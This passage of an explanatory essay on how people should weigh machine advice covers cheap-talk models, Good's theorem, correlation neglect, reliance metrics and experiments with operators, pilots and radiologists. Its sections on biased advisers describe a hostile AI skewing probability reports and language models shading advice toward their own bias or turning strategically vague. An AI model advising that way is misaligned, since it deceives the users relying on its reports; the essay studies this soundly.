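- The user has independent reasons that the machine plausibly did not consider.

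The last of these covers Meehl's broken-leg case. Lange calls this a total evidence view, but it looks more like preemption with exceptions, since the user simply defers unless one of the four situations applies. The view also doesn't specify how strong the user's independent reasons must be. The combination rule gives the likelihood ratio that those reasons would need.

According to Lange, human oversight matters apart from accountability because somebody has to notice when one of the exceptions applies. That person also has to keep their skills in practice. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet the conditions for deference easily. Medical imaging systems come close if they have a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation, and if doctors can question odd results.

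### Whose costs are in the recommendation?

Total Trust applies only to the machine's probabilities, which you combine with your own utilities. A recommended action also depends on the utilities the designer built into the machine, so even a machine with excellent probabilities can recommend the wrong action for you.

Suppose the plant's software comes from a supplier whose other customers have backup units. For them a miss costs 20, so the software recommends a shutdown only when the probability of a fault is above 33%. In this plant a miss costs 190, so the operator should shut down when the probability is above 5%. When the screen shows "keep running", the operator learns only that the probability is below 33%. If it is 1%, the operator should keep running, but if it is 27%, the operator should shut down.

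If the software relies on the alarm alone, its probability is either 27% or 0.2%. Both are below 33%, so it recommends running on every shift. The operator learns nothing from it and loses 3.80 per shift. If the screen showed the probability instead of the recommendation, the same software would reduce the loss to 0.87.

A recommendation to shut down, by contrast, would mean a probability above 33%. This is well above 5%, so an operator with no other evidence could safely follow it. In general, when the machine needs more evidence to act than you do, you can rely on its advice to act but not on its advice to hold back. When it needs less evidence than you do, the reverse is true.

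Following a recommendation based on the wrong costs raises your expected loss only when the probability lies between the software's threshold and yours. The increase is the sum of the two error costs multiplied by the distance between the probability and your threshold. At a 20% chance of a fault, the operator who follows the software's advice to keep running adds 200 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 30 to the expected loss.

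How much the wrong costs matter therefore depends on how often the probability falls between the two thresholds, 5% and 33%. If the software uses only the alarm, this happens every time the alarm sounds. If it uses both the alarm and the inspection, the probability is 78%, about 2% or 0.01%, all outside that range, so the software would make the right recommendation for this plant every time.

### An adviser with aims of its own

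The supplier's software applies the same threshold regardless of how the operator responds. An adviser that wants a particular outcome might instead choose its messages according to how the listener will react, in which case the listener can't take even a reported probability at face value.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this problem for an adviser who knows something the decision maker doesn't. Their model is one of what economists call *cheap talk*, in which sending a message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the listener can't check what it says. Suppose the operator must decide how long to close the unit for repairs, and the right length is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 week. The adviser knows the right length but works for the repair contractor and wants the closure to be longer by b, the *bias*. Each side's loss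 is the square of the gap between the actual closure and the one it wants.

If the operator believed every report, the adviser would add b to the true figure. An operator who expected this would subtract b, which would give the adviser a reason to add more. The operator therefore can't rely on exact reports. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the right length.

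Take the case of two intervals, "short" and "long", that meet at a length c. On hearing "short", the operator closes the unit for c/2, the middle of the lower interval. On hearing "long", the operator closes it for (1 + c)/2. If the right length is exactly c, the adviser must be indifferent between these two closures, since otherwise it would misreport lengths close to c. The closure it wants, c + b, must therefore be halfway between them:

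c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

This gives c = ½ − 2b. With a bias of 0.1, "short" means less than 0.3 of a week and "long" means anything more. When the bias reaches 1/4, c falls to zero and the lower interval disappears. The adviser would then say "long" in every case, so its advice would be uninformative.

A smaller bias allows more intervals, each longer than the one below it by 4b. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but showed that the theorem is correct.) The operator could instead let the adviser set the length of the closure. The adviser would use all its information and overshoot by b every time, for an average squared error of b².

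| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Average squared error if the operator decides after hearing the advice | Average squared error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Whenever the advice carries any information, the operator does better by handing over the decision. Even at a bias of 1/4, when advice is worthless, delegating is better than deciding alone. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that delegating to a better-informed agent beats asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. Except when the conflict is extreme, keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off than full delegation, because an adviser that expects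 vetoes has a reason to tailor its proposals to avoid them.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that this advantage of delegation can disappear when the conflict itself depends on what the adviser knows. In their laboratory experiment, a worker knew which of four situations had arisen, and a manager had to make sure the right project was chosen. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted, so their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibria predict. Managers could make the decision themselves or delegate it, with the option of ruling out some projects. They often kept the decision, and those who delegated ruled out more projects when conflict was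 more likely.

### What this implies for AI advisers

The limit of 1/4 comes from one model that assumes a uniform range of possibilities, squared losses and a bias that both sides know, so it isn't a general measure of how much misalignment makes an AI system's advice useless. The model doesn't apply to a vibration alarm, which has no stake in the decision, or to an adviser whose reports the operator can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie.

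Language models don't seem to play the game as the theory predicts, even when they have the biased adviser's goal. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the adviser's role and told them the payoffs. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, rather than a vague interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, messages at a bias of 0.12 scored 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

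Such reports are harmless to a listener who knows the bias and can subtract it. The study measured how much an algorithm could recover after it had learned from many messages how reports related to the truth. A user who doesn't know the bias and believes the number would be off by the full b each time. The models may also not remain this open. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they can be strategically vague when prompted. Training might also produce advisers that differ from the classical ones. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) shows that when the adviser is an algorithm that learns from rewards, payoffs can exceed those of the best equilibrium even if the two sides' interests differ.

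A user may not know whether an AI system shares their aims. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a system whose objective is either to help or to do harm. A risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0, so without further information the best choice is to treat nobody. The system receives an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how likely each group is to benefit.

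Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit. An honest report leads to an average payoff of 0.4. A hostile system could instead report that two thirds of the larger group would benefit and nobody in the smaller group would. That report matches the known overall rate of 40%, so checking it against that rate wouldn't expose the lie. The doctors would then treat the larger group, 60% of all patients, without benefiting anyone, and the average payoff would be −0.6. Using the system is better than treating nobody only if the best case, an honest report, gets more than 60% of the weight.

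Doctors can limit the damage by restricting the patient information the system receives. If 25% of patients need treatment and the system can distinguish only a particular 1% of patients from the rest, its false reports can cause needless treatment for at most that 1%. Fudenberg and Liang find that the best compromise between trust and distrust is to reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment and leave everyone else in a single pool.

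## When does advice add value, and how can accurate advice do harm?

A machine can make a person's decisions worse even when it is accurate and not hostile. This may seem impossible, because an ideal reasoner never expects to lose by looking at free information before choosing, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 paper.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, says Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the better-informed figure if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good answered that a person who uses more evidence can expect to choose better. Torsell traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish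 logician Janina Hosiasson.

The plant's original alarm, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, illustrates the proof. The table splits each action's expected loss per shift into the part from shifts with an alarm and the part from shifts without one.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.49 | 9.31 | 9.80 |
| Keep running | 3.42 | 0.38 | 3.80 |

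Without the alarm, the operator must take the same action on every shift, so the best choice is the row with the lower total loss, 3.80. With the alarm, the operator can choose a different row in each column, which reduces the loss to 0.49 + 0.38 = 0.87. Choosing column by column is never worse than choosing one row, because the operator can pick the same row both times, and it is better unless one row is best in every column. In terms of utility, as Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

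Good compared having a signal with having none, while Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared two signals. One signal is *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, a person who sees it can do at least as well as a person who sees the other, whatever the true state. Blackwell proved that this holds if adding random noise to the first signal could reproduce the second. He also proved the converse for problems with two states, such as faulty and healthy. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) proved the equivalence without limiting the number of possible outputs.

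Suppose a rival alarm catches 80% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. An operator with the original alarm could match those rates by randomly ignoring 2 in 17 alarms and acting as if the alarm had sounded on 1 in 17 silent shifts. The original is therefore at least as good, whatever the plant's costs. But if the rival catches 99% of faults, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, an operator can't use either alarm to imitate the other, and the better choice depends on the costs. If a miss costs 190, the original is better, with an expected loss of 0.87 compared with 2.00 for the rival. If a miss costs 1,900, the rival is better, with an expected loss of 2.34 compared with 4.29 for the original.

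QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that someone with more information can always ignore some of it. A person who sees both their own evidence and the machine's output can therefore decide as they would without the machine.

### What the proofs assume

These results hold under four assumptions:

- Looking at the information costs nothing, including time and attention.
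- The person understands the source, including how its evidence is related to their own.
- After looking, the person updates by Bayes' rule and takes the best action.
- Looking changes nothing else. It doesn't affect how much the person values each outcome, how likely each action is to succeed, or how much other evidence the person gathers.

Good's proof is about a person's own expectations, so someone who misunderstands the source will still expect to gain from it. For example, an operator who wrongly treats two readings of one sensor as independent will expect a benefit that may not occur.

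Schwarz gives an example in which learning something changes the value of an outcome. You would rather read a crime novel than a biography, and someone offers you a free plot summary that names the villain. Reading the summary would spoil the novel, so you would then choose the biography. You are therefore better off declining the summary, even if it is accurate.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would choose without help, and puts $1 in that box. If the prediction is reliable, you can expect to win $1. A friend then offers you a note that names the right box 90% of the time. If you read the note, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to $0.90, because the note is less reliable than your own choice would have been.

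Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the usual reply that learning has a hidden cost in the apparent exceptions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem may be false and that the correct advice is to make your action depend on the answer to a question. On their view, looking first is rational only when it helps you do this. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that the theorem also fails under plausible decision rules for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to be represented by a single probability. A scientist who doesn't know how good a new language model is may be in that position.

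### Standalone and marginal value

The alarm is worth 2.93 per shift to an operator with no other evidence. An operator who inspects the unit has an expected loss of 1.17 without the alarm and 0.60 with it, so the alarm is worth only 0.57 to that operator.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call 2.93 the alarm's standalone value and 0.57 its *marginal value*:

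marginal value of advice = value of both sources together − value of the person's evidence alone

The alarm's marginal value is lower because the alarm and the inspection can partly replace each other. Marginal value can also be higher than standalone value. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and within each group their flags are independent. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two flags raise it to 83%.

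Suppose needless treatment and missed disease are equally bad, so that the treatment threshold is 50%. Neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's would then justify treatment alone, so each has a standalone value of zero. In a million patients, the two flags would coincide for 490 of the 1,000 sick and about 100 of the 999,000 healthy. Treating these patients would prevent 490 errors and cause about 100, so combining the AI's flag with the doctor's gives a net reduction of about 390 errors.

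Amin and colleagues prove that marginal value can be any multiple of standalone value, including zero. Tests of an AI system on its own are therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a particular person. A new version may score higher only because it has become better at things the person already knew.

Marginal value is also only what the person could gain by using the advice perfectly. The actual result is

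realised gain = marginal value − loss from misuse

Suppose the operator becomes overcautious and shuts down when either the alarm or the inspection points to a fault, instead of only when both do. This policy catches nearly every fault but stops 14.5% of healthy units, for an expected loss of 1.44. That is 0.84 more than if the operator shut down only when both pointed to a fault. Used correctly, the alarm would have cut the expected loss by 0.57 compared with the inspection alone, so misusing it leaves the operator 0.27 worse off than with the inspection alone.

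For losses such as squared error, Amin and colleagues prove that the loss from misuse is the average distance between the ideal decisions and the actual ones. A researcher who knows the ideal decisions can therefore calculate this loss without knowing how each case turned out. Their result compares the assisted person with someone who uses their own evidence perfectly. A person who uses their own evidence badly may gain more from advice than the formula implies, because the advice can also correct those mistakes.

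### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues then study one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in a model where a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as how many days a bearing will last, and the loss is the squared error. The person and the AI each average some clues from a large pool, where each clue equals the true value plus its own random noise. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

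*Precision* is 1 divided by the variance, so it rises in proportion to the number of clues. P is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H is the precision of the person's clues, and A is the precision of the AI's clues. All the errors follow bell curves, so the expected loss is 1/(P + H) for the person alone and 1/(P + A) for the AI alone.

A person who neglects correlation weights the AI's estimate as if it shared no clues with their own. With T = P + H + A, the expected loss is

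1/T + 2λA/T²

If the sources were independent, the loss would be 1/T. The rest of the loss comes from the shared clues. An error in a shared clue pushes both estimates in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't cancel it.

Setting this loss below that of the person alone and simplifying shows that advice helps only if

A > (P + H) × (2λ − 1)

The AI alone does better than the assisted person if

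2λA × (P + A) > H × (P + H + A)

When P and H are both 1 and the overlap is 0.67, advice helps if the AI's precision is above 0.68, and the AI should decide alone if its precision is above 1.10.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who neglects correlation, with AI | Ideal person, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
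| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

At a precision of 0.3, the advice has a marginal value of 0.009, but the person loses 0.020 by misusing it, so they would do better without it. At 1.0, the AI and the person do equally well, and the assisted person does better than either. At 1.4, the assisted person does better than they would alone, but worse than the AI. An ideal person would still do slightly better than the AI.

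The best arrangement depends on the overlap. If the overlap is below one half, even a very weak AI helps. With an overlap of 0.45, for instance, the assisted person does best until the AI's precision reaches about 1.55. If the overlap is above a second limit, ½ + H/(2(P + H)), which is 0.75 here, the assisted person is never the best choice. The person should then decide alone until the AI becomes more precise than they are, after which the AI should decide alone.

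Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays about the same as AI systems improve, provided each new system draws more clues at random from the same accessible pool. The overlap could change if AI systems gained new sensors or people began to look at different things. Amin and colleagues also conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But in their model, an AI can use up its accessible clues before it reaches the threshold. If a doctor learns a lot from examining patients in person, and the AI can't access that information, the assisted doctor may remain the best choice.

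The harm from weak advice also depends on how much weight the person gives it, and some distrust of the machine can make up for correlation neglect. In the model, the person knows the AI's precision exactly and gives its estimate full weight. With an overlap of 0.67 and an AI precision of 0.3, halving that weight would reduce the person's loss from 0.511 to 0.492, enough for the advice to help.

Correlation neglect may also be harmless when the decision is between two actions. In the plant, when a loose mounting distorted both the alarm and the inspection, the operator estimated a 78% chance of a fault, but the correct figure was 41%. If the shutdown threshold is 5%, the operator should shut down at either figure, but if it is 50%, the mistake leads to a needless shutdown.

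The example of the overcautious operator shows that misuse can outweigh marginal value without any of the model's special assumptions, but the limits of 0.5 and 0.75 apply only to this model. Amin and colleagues cite experiments on correlation neglect, including one with radiologists, but say researchers still need to measure overlap in real domains.

### When overruling the machine is costly

A person who understands the advice perfectly may still follow it too often. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision maker who suffers an extra loss after overruling a recommendation and turning out to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may fear the repercussions if the defendant commits a crime. The extra loss could also be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than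 gains of the same size, and they may judge what counts as a loss relative to the recommendation.

If running a faulty unit after an alarm adds a loss of D, the operator's threshold for shutting down after an alarm falls from F/(F + M) to F/(F + M + D).

Suppose the plant has a cheaper alarm that catches only 80% of faults, with the same false-alarm rate of 5%. If the alarm sounds but the inspection is clear, the chance of a fault is 1.8%. The company wants the operator to keep the plant running, since its threshold for shutting down is 5%. But if blame for a fault would add 400 to the operator's own loss, the operator's threshold is 10/600, or 1.7%, and they shut down.

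The operator then obeys every alarm, and the inspection no longer affects any decision. The company's expected loss is 1.25 per shift, compared with 1.17 when the operator had only the inspection. Without the fear of blame, the same alarm would have lowered the loss to 0.96.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in some settings, every rule for giving recommendations is worse than giving none. The distortion tends to be larger when the decision is harder. A person who is certain of the right answer after seeing the recommendation runs no risk of being wrong, so the extra penalty doesn't affect them. In the plant, teaching the operator more about probability wouldn't help, because they already have the probabilities right. The company would have to change either the recommendations or the penalty for a reasonable override that turns out badly.

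McLaughlin and Spiess advise giving a kind of recommendation less often if people are afraid to overrule it. They prove this is right when the extra loss is small and some technical conditions hold. They also suggest having the machine output "don't know" in borderline cases. The person then learns that the machine's risk estimate is intermediate, and can use their own evidence without penalty.

Even when people have no such fear, the machine's best recommendation may differ from the decision it should make alone. In one of the paper's examples, the person and the machine each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the numbers add up to at least 1. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as needless caution. A machine deciding alone should be cautious whenever its number is above 0.05, but one that only advises should recommend caution when its number is above 0.5, because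 dividing the range in half gives the person the most useful information to combine with their own.

### When advice replaces effort

Advice can also do harm if the person stops gathering evidence. With the cheaper alarm, an operator who stops inspecting and obeys the alarm has an expected loss of 1.25 per shift, the same as one who is afraid to overrule it.

The operator may have a good reason to stop inspecting once an alarm is installed. Suppose an inspection takes effort worth 0.50 to the operator, who must do it before knowing whether the alarm will sound. With no alarm installed, inspecting reduces the expected loss by 2.63, so it is worth the effort. With one installed, inspecting reduces the expected loss by only 0.29, which is less than the effort is worth.

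An operator who cares equally about the company's losses and their own effort should therefore stop inspecting once the alarm arrives. Their total loss, including effort, falls from 1.67 to 1.25, so the alarm benefits them, as Good's theorem implies. But the company bears none of the effort, and its loss rises from 1.17 to 1.25.

The harm disappears if the operator can wait to see whether the alarm sounds before deciding to inspect. An inspection can change the decision only when the alarm has sounded, which happens on 6.5% of shifts. The operator would inspect only on those shifts, and the company's loss would fall to 0.96. Whether an alarm discourages useful effort can therefore depend on when the person has to make that effort.

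### Building advice around what people miss

Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. In their model, the AI with a precision of 0.3 did harm at an overlap of 0.67. At an overlap of 0.2, the same AI would lower the person's loss from 0.500 to 0.457, even though it would be no more accurate on its own.

To do this, a designer must first find out what people miss. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use records of past decisions and their outcomes to estimate a signal's marginal value. They train one model to predict outcomes from people's decisions alone, and another to predict them from the decisions and the signal. The marginal value is how much better an ideal decision maker would do with both the decisions and the signal than with the decisions alone.

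They applied this approach to an existing study in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information useful for the decision, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%. The analysis can also identify clues that people neglect. One was whether a face flickered, which could have improved people's judgements more than the AI's.

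Guo and colleagues also tested whether an AI with a higher marginal value helps people more. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, and then to revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features, but the researchers added noise to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. Both were wrong by about 14% on average, but the AI that used the disguised features had a marginal value of 4.6 percentage points of error, and the other had 2.0.

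The AI with the higher marginal value reduced people's errors by 6.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the other, so people used little of the extra information. Both reductions are larger than the marginal values because the marginal values assume the best possible use of people's first guesses, and the guesses themselves were less accurate than that. Some participants also saw highlights on the features that gave the AI information people's guesses lacked. For them, the reductions were 6.9 points with the higher-value AI and 5.3 with the other. A standard explanation of how each feature affected the prediction did no better than no explanation. The experiment is a proof of concept, since the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge.

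In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to point out information that an existing recommendation does not account for. The model reads a text, such as a radiologist's report, together with a recommendation, such as another AI's estimate from the X-ray, and lists relevant findings from the text. The training reward depends on how much those findings would improve the decision of an ideal reasoner who already has the recommendation. Findings that are not in the text earn no reward.

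In one test, 232 people judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of a large group of annotators, and participants saw the view of one demographic group as a recommendation. They were right 49.8% of the time with no further help and 60.9% with ComplLLM's findings. A direct prediction from another trained model didn't help (48.2%), although the prediction contained more useful information than any other kind of help in the study.

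ComplLLM's findings helped participants by making existing evidence easier to use. The findings came from conversations that the participants could already read, so an ideal reader would have gained nothing from them. Language models can benefit too. When a model predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, ComplLLM's findings raised its accuracy from 76.6% to 78.9%, even though it already had the reviews they came from.

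Two physicians who examined the system's findings on heart problems thought most of them made medical sense, but in one case the system missed the patient's history of heart trouble. The system also leaves out findings that are too rare in the training data for it to estimate their effect reliably, so the person would still have to notice facts like Meehl's broken leg without help.

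## How well do people use machine advice in experiments?

Researchers have run many experiments to see how well people use machine advice. Many studies call reliance *appropriate* if people accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this standard is misleading because people have to decide before they know whether the advice is right.

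In the plant, the usual standard would count every shutdown after a false alarm as over-reliance, even though an operator who had no other information was right to obey the alarm every time. It also treats all mistakes alike, so following advice that was slightly less likely to be right than one's own judgement counts the same as following advice that was almost certainly wrong.

The standard can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. If people with a machine's help do worse than the machine alone, they seem to rely on it too little, because they would have done better by always following it. But researchers often find that most of the same people's mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which by the same standard is relying on it too much.

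### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues define *reliance* as the probability that a person goes with the machine when the two disagree. They compare the person with an ideal decision maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the machine's recommendation, and who picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The comparison uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following the person or always following the machine, whichever is better.
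- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision maker's score.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the ideal decision maker's score if they must follow the machine as often as the real person did.
- The *actual score* is what the real person achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the two answers can add. Each kind of loss is a share of that gap:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

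discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

*Reliance loss* comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* from following it in the wrong cases.

In the plant, the alarm and the operator's inspection disagree on 14% of shifts. Always following the alarm loses 0.87 per shift and always following the inspection loses 1.17, so the baseline is 0.87. The ideal operator shuts down only when both indicate a fault, and loses 0.60. This operator follows the alarm in 68% of disagreements, the ones where the alarm is silent.

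| Operator | Reliance on the alarm | Expected loss per shift | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 68% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the alarm | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0 |
| Follows the alarm in a random 68% of disagreements | 68% | 0.97 | 0 | 136% |

The operator in the last row follows the alarm exactly as often as the ideal operator, but does worse than someone who always obeys it. Trusting the alarm more would reduce this operator's loss to 0.87 at best. To reduce it further, the operator has to learn when to follow the alarm despite disagreeing with it.

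Guo and colleagues re-analysed three experiments in this way. In one, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was so much better that always following it would have beaten the participants' performance under every form of assistance. Even an ideal decision maker would have gained very little from the participants' own answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone. Participants did better when they knew the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. The reliance loss was similar in both groups, but those who knew the accuracy had a lower discrimination loss.

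Bansal and colleagues (2021) used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers didn't improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. According to the re-analysis, people did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss, so an explanation would be more useful if it helped people recognise the questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

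In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the re-analysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

These losses are measured against an estimate of what an ideal decision maker could achieve. When nearly every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, an ideal decision maker fitted to the experiment's own data can seem to know every answer in advance, which exaggerates people's shortfall. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

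### An aid that was right 93% of the time

Bartlett and McCarley gave people nearly ideal conditions for combining their own judgement with a machine's. In three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images made of random dots contained more orange or more blue. An automated aid gave its judgement before each image appeared, and its mistakes were independent of the participants'. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each answer whether they had been right.

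Participants were correct about 84% of the time without the aid and about 90% of the time with it. They would have done better by always following its advice.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' sensitivity (d′) with the predictions of seven rules for combining a person's judgement with the aid's. The aid's sensitivity was 3.

| Rule | Predicted sensitivity minus actual sensitivity |
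|---|---|
| Average the two readings, giving more weight to the more sensitive source | +1.00 |
| Average the two readings with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Use the ideal cut-off for each of the aid's answers | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either source does | +0.46 |
| Let the more sensitive source decide every time | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin when the sources disagree | −0.27 |

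Only the coin toss did clearly worse than the participants. Participants moved their cut-offs in the right direction after getting the aid's advice, but only about half as far as they should have. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, so participants could have followed it when the evidence was strong and overruled it otherwise. They did no better with this information than without it. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

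The results don't show how participants reached their decisions. A model in which everyone moves their cut-off too little fits the data about as well as one in which each person defers to the aid at random, at their own rate. Under the cut-off model, people are more likely to overrule the aid when they are confident, as they should be, whereas under the random-deference model their confidence makes no difference. Bartlett and McCarley think the cut-off model is more plausible, partly because the other requires deference rates to be spread almost evenly between 0 and 100%.

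### Mistakes that an aid introduces

The dot task showed participants the evidence, but in a flight simulation that Skitka describes in the NASA report, people had to look for it. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

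Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. These were mistakes regardless of how much harm each of the two errors would do, because the instruments showed the correct answer.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. These totals count all events equally. If the events on which the aid failed had mattered twice as much as the others, the students would have been better off without it.

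A second experiment, with 144 students, tested ways to prevent these errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling students that they must check. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. It didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, perhaps because nothing reminds people to check when the aid is silent.

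Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a related simulation. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which also reports on the published version of the student experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). The pilots had five other indicators of an engine fire to check, and said afterwards that the warning alone would not have been enough.

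### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023) reports the most detailed test of experts. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had seen. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart.

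Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored answers against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, who saw the X-ray and the history. If the AI noticed something real that the specialists missed, this standard would count it as an error. Several alternative standards led to similar results.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It gave a patient with a condition a higher probability of having it than a patient without it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have raised this to 88%.

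The AI's predictions reduced the average gap between radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Accuracy rose when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure without the AI became more accurate with it, but those who were highly confident that a condition was absent became less accurate.

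To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and calculate the AI's likelihood ratio while taking their own reading into account. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. For example, if a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50% and receives independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18, the probability should rise to 95%. With a weight of 0.26, it rises only to 68%.

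Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. The best-fitting model also includes correlation neglect, which means that radiologists treat the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent even though both come from the same X-ray. This mistake can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. On its own, the prediction is a reason for more concern. But if the radiologist has already noticed the shadow behind the prediction, and the AI usually reports 60% for such shadows, then a report of 30% should make the radiologist less concerned.

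This kind of reversal occurred when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists who saw the prediction raised their probabilities on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

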